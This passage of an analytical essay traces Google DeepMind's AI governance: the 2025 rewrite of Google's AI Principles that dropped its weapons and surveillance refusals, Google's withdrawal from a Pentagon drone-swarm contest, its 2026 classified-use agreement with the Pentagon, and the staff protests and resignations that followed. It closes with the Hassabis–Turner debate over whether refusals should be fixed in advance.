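On paper, the membership changed from the IRC's mix of ethicists, engineers and policy staff to the RSC's senior leaders from across the laboratory. Senior leaders can stop a project more easily, but they may also have more to lose commercially by doing so. The RSC recommends whether a model should go ahead and on what conditions. This role is clearer than anything DeepMind published about the IRC's powers, but managers can still reject the RSC's recommendations.

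Google DeepMind explains on its undated *Responsibility & Safety* page that the RSC evaluates research, projects and collaborations "against our AI Principles". Slides the company presented in September 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024) contain much of the same text. They also mention the company's pledges against lethal autonomous weapons, which the page does not. That omission doesn't withdraw the pledges, and the company has not publicly renounced the one it signed in 2018.

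Searches turn up no notice that DeepMind withdrew or revised the Operating Principles. The post by Kavukcuoglu and colleagues carries no correction and still describes the principles in the present tense. Google's principles had probably replaced them in practice by October 2023, because those were the rules the company named when a government asked, though the Operating Principles could in theory still be in force.

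The language of widespread benefit lasted longer than the refusals. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists "promoting widespread benefits" among the topics for a council of senior managers and Alphabet board members that advises on artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Google also reported that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind decides whether to approve the release of new models, but it's unclear whether selling an existing model to a new customer counts as a launch.

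### The 2025 rewrite

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced new AI Principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. The new version dropped the list of applications Google would not pursue and replaced the seven objectives with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
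| Benefits and risks | Where there is a material risk of harm, Google proceeds "only" if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Google develops AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons | Refused | No mention |
| Surveillance | Refused if it violates internationally accepted norms | No mention, though Google promises to promote privacy |
| International law and human rights | Google refuses technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Google uses oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them |
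| Custom or general-purpose technology | A factor in judging uses | Not in the principles, but the announcement lists it as a factor |

Google still promises to weigh benefits against risks, but in looser terms. The promise now covers every project, whether or not the risk is material, which is an improvement. However, Google dropped the word "only" and moved the sentence under "bold innovation". Read literally, a promise to build things whose benefits outweigh their risks doesn't rule out building other things. Google presumably doesn't intend that reading, since Hassabis and Manyika promised that the company would be "always evaluating specific work" this way.

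The reference to human rights changed more. In 2018 human rights were a reason to turn a technology down, but now they are one of several goals for Google's procedures, alongside "user goals" and social responsibility. Google doesn't explain what happens when a user's goals conflict with human rights. Hassabis and Manyika were firmer in their announcement, writing that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, but they made that promise in a blog post rather than in the principles.

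ConductAtlas, a service that archives company policies, captured the text on 24 September 2026, and both surviving clauses were still in it. The service had recorded no change by its last capture on 21 October.

The 2018 list ruled out missile guidance software regardless of its benefits. Under the new principles, Google could argue that a more accurate missile spares bystanders or protects a democracy, and then decide for itself whether that argument is good enough.

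Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons for the rewrite. AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks. They also described a "global competition" for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win, with companies and governments working together on AI that "supports national security". Only the last reason has much to do with weapons. The spread of chatbots may justify updating a document from 2018, but it doesn't explain why Google needed to drop its refusal to build weapons.

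Before the rewrite, DeepMind had called its Operating Principles "consistent with Google's AI Principles". If the Operating Principles are still in force, they now rule out, under the heading "Weapons...", something that the parent company's principles allow. Neither company has publicly explained how the two fit together.

### The drone contest

A year after the rewrite, Google did turn down a weapons-related project. It had entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, and its proposal was among those that advanced. On 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting the proposal, Google told the government it was dropping out. The decision followed an ethics review, according to internal records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

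Google officially attributed the withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing". BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that a spokesperson added that the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective". Both explanations could be true. The reporting doesn't establish whether the review caused the withdrawal, or whether the RSC or another group conducted the review.

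Still, this is the best public evidence that somebody inside Google can stop a project on ethical grounds. DeepMind never published a comparable case about the IRC. Even Turner, a severe critic, concluded from it that Google has an ethics review "with teeth that bite, at least sometimes". But the public learned of the review only because Bloomberg saw the records. By citing resources, Google avoided setting a precedent that staff or critics could hold it to on the next contract.

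### The Pentagon agreement

The next contract came within three months. In 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google. According to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), in January 2026 it gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept any-lawful-use terms, which let a government customer use a model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, a rival AI company, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the terms.

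Google signed on 27 April 2026. A Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg, and Google confirmed that it had amended its existing contract, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports. The public hasn't seen the full text. The details come from The Information, whose report Reuters could not verify. The Jerusalem Post carried Reuters' summary of the main terms:

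- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", including on classified networks, which the military uses for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting.
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- The parties agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including to select targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control".
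- Google gets no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

The sentence about surveillance and weapons has the same kind of ambiguity as Google's old weapons refusal. If "without appropriate human oversight" applies to both, the parties have no objection to domestic mass surveillance as long as somebody oversees it. The word "domestic" also leaves out people in other countries, a limit the 2018 refusal of surveillance didn't have.

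On either reading, the sentence probably doesn't bind the Pentagon, according to legal experts in Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. They added that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. A limit to lawful uses therefore excludes less than it seems to.

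Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract also gave some guarantee against domestic surveillance, but he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract and that the rest might undermine the guarantee.

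### Google's defence

Google defended the agreement. A spokesperson said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google also told Axios that it remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote to staff that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*.

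There is a reasonable case for these statements. Google is selling a commercial model that other customers also use, which is very different from building a weapon. Even a Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run inside a drone. An elected government also has a better claim than a software company to decide how its armed forces operate within the law.

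This reasoning would explain why Google left the drone contest and then signed the agreement. The contest required custom work on autonomous drones, while the agreement provided access to a general-purpose product. Hassabis and Manyika had listed that distinction as a factor in 2025. If Google's reviewers still follow it, they may be applying something like the old principal-purpose test, even though the text that contained it is no longer in force.

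Google can also point out that its rivals had agreed to similar terms. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had named eight companies with agreements for classified networks. But if the Pentagon can get similar models from seven other suppliers, Google's participation adds little to national security, just as it adds little danger.

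Management also reassured staff that the Pentagon was getting only "API access", meaning that the Pentagon's software sends requests to Google's model and receives answers. Turner considers this misleading, because a provider can check an ordinary customer's API requests for misuse, but he guesses that the military runs Gemini on servers inside its own secure network, where Google would see none of the requests. His guess is plausible, since Google Cloud had said in May 2025 that Gemini was available for Top Secret work and that the Defense Department had authorised Google's "air-gapped" equipment, which has no outside connection, for classified use.

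### How staff responded

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed it. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". The researcher who spoke to Nolan said the letter later gathered about a thousand signatures.

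In 2018 over 3,000 employees protested against Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. This time it told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists. The researcher added that many colleagues didn't know about the agreement because Google had never clearly announced it internally. The smaller petition may therefore reflect fear or ignorance as well as a change of opinion.

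On 5 May, DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes one union as saying the workers want to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military.

Several people resigned. Turner left on 9 June. Days later, Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that a Google director had quit over the military contracts. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not "sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings.

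Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, left on 20 October. She had stopped working the day after the agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). In a farewell letter, she wrote that she no longer believed the company's technology would have "a net positive impact on society". The company uses the same test, weighing benefits against risks, but had reached the opposite conclusion.

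The BBC found other staff who had left or were leaving but gave no total. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC's report at length, including statements from employees that their contracts forbid them to criticise Google publicly. Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a "consistent process" that includes compliance with its AI Principles, and that it protects staff who raise concerns from retaliation.

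Jeff Dean, who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge, left in the summer to start a company. Turner welcomed his departure but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon.

### Should a refusal be fixed in advance?

In his 2025 interview with Perrigo, Hassabis argued that the rewrite changed little. He said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental requirement had always been that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm, which he called a "high bar". He also said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted.

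He is right that Google weighed benefits against risks from the start, but in 2018 it also refused to work on weapons and surveillance, whatever the benefit. Removing those refusals was a substantial change, and he had announced it himself.

Hassabis's better argument is about rules in general. Turner quotes a passage from the biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, in which Hassabis says that anyone who fixes bright lines years in advance will "probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He was talking about a safety charter for DeepMind, but the point applies to weapons too. It was unclear whether Google's 2018 list allowed the sale of a chatbot to a defence ministry, and on one reading the list ruled out missile interceptors. A company that had promised never to change such a list couldn't correct its mistakes.

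Turner replies that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. "I'll decide when I see it" commits them to nothing, so nobody can violate it. Commitment matters most when a customer is powerful, because the pressure to sign also affects the judgement of the people deciding. When refusing would be expensive, they may sincerely conclude that the benefits are large.

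In spring 2026 Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for better limits on government use of Google's AI. Humans would have to control each use of force, and the government could not use the AI for bulk profiling of people who weren't already under investigation. The proposal allowed missile defence, logistics and much intelligence work. A panel of seven senior staff would advise on contracts, and a yearly internal report would disclose any cases where Google's leaders overrode it. The panel and Google's chief scientist could drop either limit if Congress passed substantial laws on the subject. Hassabis sent the proposal to senior policy staff, who, according to Turner, never gave him an assessment.

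The proposal is a good answer to the worry that a company might draw its lines in the wrong place. The company can move a line and explain why. Google could have dropped its other refusals and kept a narrow one on lethal autonomous weapons, which DeepMind had already pledged not to support. The difficulty of predicting the future doesn't justify having no fixed refusals.

Turner's other main objection is that Google can't evaluate uses it doesn't know about. The government won't tell Google when it uses Gemini to plan a bombing, so nobody at the company will know when the harms start to exceed the benefits. Google could answer that it can judge the agreement as a whole, as a carmaker can when it sells trucks to an army without tracking each one. That is fair when the seller has a good idea of how the customer behaves. But Google's own test refers to "foreseeable" risks, and Google accepted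 terms that make the risks harder to foresee and don't let it veto a lawful use that turns out badly.

The two men also disagree about what insiders can achieve. Hassabis told his biographer that even a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that it was better to earn trust and take part in decisions. Turner asks what this achieved, given that the agreement contains no binding limit on weapons or surveillance. He admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, which outsiders can't check. The drone contest is some evidence for Hassabis's view, since an internal review may well have stopped that project. But an insider faces the same pressure as a board, and also has colleagues and company shares to think about.

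Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, and thinks Google should then have walked away. Anthropic's experience suggests the Pentagon might have penalized Google for doing so. The Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Anthropic had to go to court, where a judge described the designation as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".
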